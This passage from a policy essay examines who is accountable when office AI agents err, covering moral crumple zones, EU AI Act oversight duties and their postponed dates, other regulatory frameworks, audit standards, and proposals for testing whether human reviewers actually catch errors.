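A finance department could combine several of these ideas in a monthly check. A bookkeeper would process ten randomly chosen invoices from the original documents, without seeing the agent's work, and then compare the results. At 20 minutes each, this would take a little over three hours. A colleague could settle any disagreements by checking the contract or asking the supplier. Ten invoices are too few to estimate the agent's error rate, but after a year the department would have 120 comparisons and a record of how often the agent and the bookkeeper were each wrong. If the bookkeeper began making more mistakes, the department would have evidence of fading skill in time to provide more practice.

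## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

The finance agent needs the manager's approval for any payment above €5,000, and the log names the manager as the approver. Suppose the agent asks to pay a courier €9,000, and the courier's account number is new. To judge the request, the manager would need the email that announced the new account, the record of any phone call to the courier, and the automated reviewer's warning, which went onto a colleague's weekly list. The approval prompt shows only the amount, the courier's name and two buttons. If the money goes to a thief, investigators will easily find out who approved the payment, but they may find little evidence of what the manager could have known.

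Outsiders can often hold a company responsible for its AI agent's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That doesn't settle who within the company is responsible for a mistake, and an employer can still discipline the manager who approved the agent's work.

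### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this kind of outcome a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for the failure of an automated system they only partly controlled, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes, although misleading or inconsistent instrument readings had contributed to those mistakes.

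Social workers who use AI to write their notes may be in a similar position. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports on interviews the Ada Lovelace Institute held in British councils. Based on these, the institute warned that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors the software introduces, which would put the blame on them, as Elish predicts. It also found that employers and policymakers weren't fully dealing with the risks and had left frontline staff to manage them alone. But the magazine reports no case of a social worker who lost a job or a lawsuit over such a note.

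Social workers also have more control than Elish's operators had. They were at the meeting and can correct the text before filing it, as one did after the software invented signs of suicidal thoughts. A social worker who files an unread account of their own meeting has made an ordinary professional mistake. How far that remains true depends on whether the employer leaves time for checking. One manager wanted to test whether the software would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one, and a social worker said that team discussions were more often about time saved than about quality. If a council fills all the saved time with extra visits, social workers will have to sign notes they have no time to check.

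The manager who approved the courier's payment fits Elish's description better, because the manager saw neither the email nor the warning. An investigator could tell whether the approver was careless or a crumple zone by checking what was on the approver's screen and how many other requests they handled that day.

### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains some of the most detailed legal rules on human oversight of AI. These rules cover only systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and they divide oversight duties between the provider and the deployer.

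The provider first has to build in automatic logging. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a high-risk system to be able to record events throughout its lifetime, including those that help people identify risks and monitor how it operates. The Act leaves the exact contents of the log open for most systems. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, including the identity of the people who verified a match. A log from an agent that ranks job applicants therefore doesn't have to name anyone who checked the ranking.

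*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs can't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what, and a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't record that. This is an interpretation by researchers, which the wording of Article 12 allows but doesn't clearly require.

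The provider also has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
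- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Some of these requirements are harder to meet with agents than with software that only gives advice. An agent that rejects applicants by email can halt in a safe state only if someone stops it before the emails go out. Making people aware of over-reliance may not help much, since even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan did worse when the AI's advice contained errors. A provider might meet that requirement by displaying a warning about over-reliance, without making anyone better at finding mistakes.

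The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think normal use presents a risk, it must suspend the system and alert the authorities. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing such a system, and must tell applicants if it is used to help make decisions about them.

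According to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person has the time, the training or the power to stop the system, all of which affect whether the deployer has met its duty.

The Act therefore requires more than assigning a person and keeping a log, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many bad outputs the overseers catch. Regulators might insist on such evidence anyway, since Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying these articles, and could use them to explain what counts as effective.

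### Which office uses are high-risk

The Act lists high-risk uses by area. In employment, they include recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on someone's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating performance. There are exceptions for minor tasks, such as narrow procedural ones, but not if the system profiles people. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives worked examples:

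| Office use | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants from their CVs | High-risk | Recruiters can override the ranking, but it is a main basis for their decision |
| Background checks that give applicants a risk score | High-risk | The score influences who advances, even with a formal human review |
| Allocating cases to a law firm's associates by billing hours and responsiveness | High-risk | It affects working conditions and careers |
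| Sorting CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Scheduling interviews | Exempt | It has no influence on who gets the job |
| Booking desks or planning business travel | Not covered | It doesn't evaluate workers or affect their employment rights |

A company can't take a system off the high-risk list just by adding a person who approves its output. In the background-check example, the Commission considers how much the score influences the decision in practice, even when a person formally reviews it. This is sensible, because people often accept a system's suggestions.

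Paying suppliers and writing spending reports aren't on the list of high-risk uses, so the finance agent can lose €9,000 without these duties applying. The same department could still create a high-risk system by accident if it used AI to rank its bookkeepers by how quickly they handled approval prompts, because evaluating workers' performance is on the list.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything, unless the provider consistently limits its use or excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. Many office agents are sold as able to do nearly any task, so many could fall under the Act. But the guidelines are still a draft,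 and even the final version wouldn't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A company that uses an agent to rank job applicants, even though the provider has clearly excluded hiring, can take on the provider's legal duties because it has changed the system's purpose. The original provider normally has to help with documentation and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The company could then be responsible for the system's design without having a right to see its technical records.

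### When the duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Lawmakers attributed the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety assessments. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

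Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain outside the rules for years. Providers often replace the model inside an agent, however, and the exemption could end sooner if regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

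The Omnibus weakened the duty to promote AI literacy, which already applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems. They must take measures to help staff understand AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An employer can probably comply by offering a course, even if staff still cannot recognise a bad output after taking it.

### Singapore, the United States and auditors

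In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's powers before using it, assign responsibility to specific people, and define the points at which a person must approve an action. It also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight is still effective, because people tire of alerts and come to trust the agent. This comes closer to requiring proof that oversight works than the three EU articles do, but companies have no legal duty to follow the advice, and it sets no minimum score for overseers.

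In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary standards. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations define, assess and document their human oversight processes, but leaves the choice of test to them. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced in February 2026, concentrates on security, agents' identities and whether different companies' agents can work together. Better identity standards would help the investigator of the courier payment establish which agent acted and on whose authority, but they wouldn't test whether oversight works.

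The accounting profession has much older rules about proving that somebody did the work. International Standard on Auditing 230 requires auditors to document their work, evidence and conclusions well enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand them. The documentation must also record who did the work, who reviewed it, and the date and extent of the review. A companion standard on quality management requires audit firms to inspect a selection of finished audits.

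These standards aren't specific to AI, and they govern the auditor rather than the client's finance department. They are still a better model than a log with a name in it, because a competent stranger must be able to follow the work, much as in the reconstruction test that Reid and colleagues suggest for agents. Through inspections, the firm may then discover that a reviewer signed off poor work. Neither standard sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and good documentation doesn't guarantee that the reviewer's judgement was sound.

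Under Article 26 of the AI Act, financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance meet the Act's monitoring duty by complying with those rules. Financial law therefore largely determines whether a bank has to prove that its overseers catch errors.

### What proof could look like

Gaube and colleagues propose a more demanding framework, in which monitoring works only if five conditions hold. Overseers must have the right information, notice the important parts, interpret them correctly and be able to act, and an effective action must be available in time. The framework doesn't prescribe particular tests for these conditions, but an employer could devise some, for example where an agent ranks job applicants and a recruiter approves each shortlist before the rejections go out.

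| Condition | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter has the right information | The recruiter has a login | The screen includes rejected applicants' CVs and the criteria for the job |
| The recruiter notices problems | A training certificate | The recruiter finds most of the planted errors at a normal pace of work |
| The recruiter interprets them correctly | A written guideline | Recruiters working separately reach the same verdict on difficult cases |
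| The recruiter is able to act | A job description | Recruiters have overruled rankings, and slower decisions didn't count against them |
| There is an action that works in time | A stop button | In an unannounced drill, the recruiter stops the rejections before they go out |

Most of this evidence would take a few days to collect, but it wouldn't show that review reduces harm, which is how Gaube and colleagues define success. To test that, the company could have experienced recruiters reassess a random sample of past applications without seeing the agent's ranking. It could then compare the number of suitable applicants the agent rejected with the number still rejected after review, and count the agent's good decisions that the reviewer overturned.

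Gaube and colleagues applied their documentation template to four cases, including hiring. In the hiring case, writing down who decided what revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight. This created a risk that neither would take full responsibility, even though two signatures on a form would have looked safer than one. The four cases show that the template can expose such gaps, but not that using it reduces harm.

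Software can't fill this gap by checking that the paperwork is complete. A program can confirm that a record in Kainan and Hershman's proposed format has an owner and a reviewer, but in their example of a programming task, both fields contain the same person's email address. That may be fine for a small code change, but a company that wanted its payments checked independently would have to make the software reject such a record.

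### The dispute over required review

In 2022, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made an influential case against relying on required human review. He argued that people mostly can't do the checking that government policies assign to them, and that requiring it also does harm by making a flawed system look acceptable and giving its vendor and owner someone else to blame. For example, an official who would never have allowed an agent to reject benefit claims alone might allow it if a caseworker clicked "confirm" on each rejection, even if the caseworker almost never disagreed. Anthropic's experiment, in which professional testers missed most of the dangerous commands, has since strengthened Green's argument.

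Defenders of required review can reply that this is an argument against bad review. In Yan's experiment with everyday tasks, people blocked more than half of the excessive actions, and a bookkeeper who phones the courier could do better. If the law stopped requiring review, companies would have less reason to pay for the phone call. This reply is convincing for a few serious actions a day but much weaker for hundreds, because employers are unlikely to pay for that much attention, and a regulator who sees only names and logs can't tell whether anyone gave it.

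The best argument for keeping a person involved is that a person can answer for the decision afterwards, as well as catch errors. Kainan and Hershman point out that the controls on programmers' work assume an author who is still there for colleagues to question later, whereas an agent's session ends and leaves nobody to ask. A rejected applicant can ask a recruiter for reasons and a second look, and the recruiter has a reputation to lose. Without a recruiter, the employer can blame the provider's model, the provider can blame the employer's instructions, and the applicant may have no way to find out which is right.

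Critics can fairly reply that Air Canada had to pay although no employee had approved its chatbot's reply, so a company can be answerable without an employee approving its agent's actions. But compensation after a complaint does little for applicants who never learn that the agent misread their CV, and it doesn't ensure that anyone in the company has the power to correct the agent.

Much of the dispute comes from making the same person catch errors and answer for the system, though these can be separate jobs. The person responsible for an agent should be able to change its permissions, pay for checks and switch it off, which usually means a senior manager. Review of individual actions is worth requiring where the company can show that its reviewers catch errors. Where it can't, it should block the action or find another safeguard, such as a day's delay before money goes to a new account.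 Green similarly proposed that agencies should have to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it.

Some critics would drop the human reviewer wherever an automated check catches more mistakes. That may well be right for routine payments, but it is less clear for hiring, because an applicant may reasonably want a person to consider their case even if a machine would make slightly fewer mistakes. In the courier case, the finance director should have to explain why the approval prompt left out the new account number before anyone disciplines the manager who pressed "approve".
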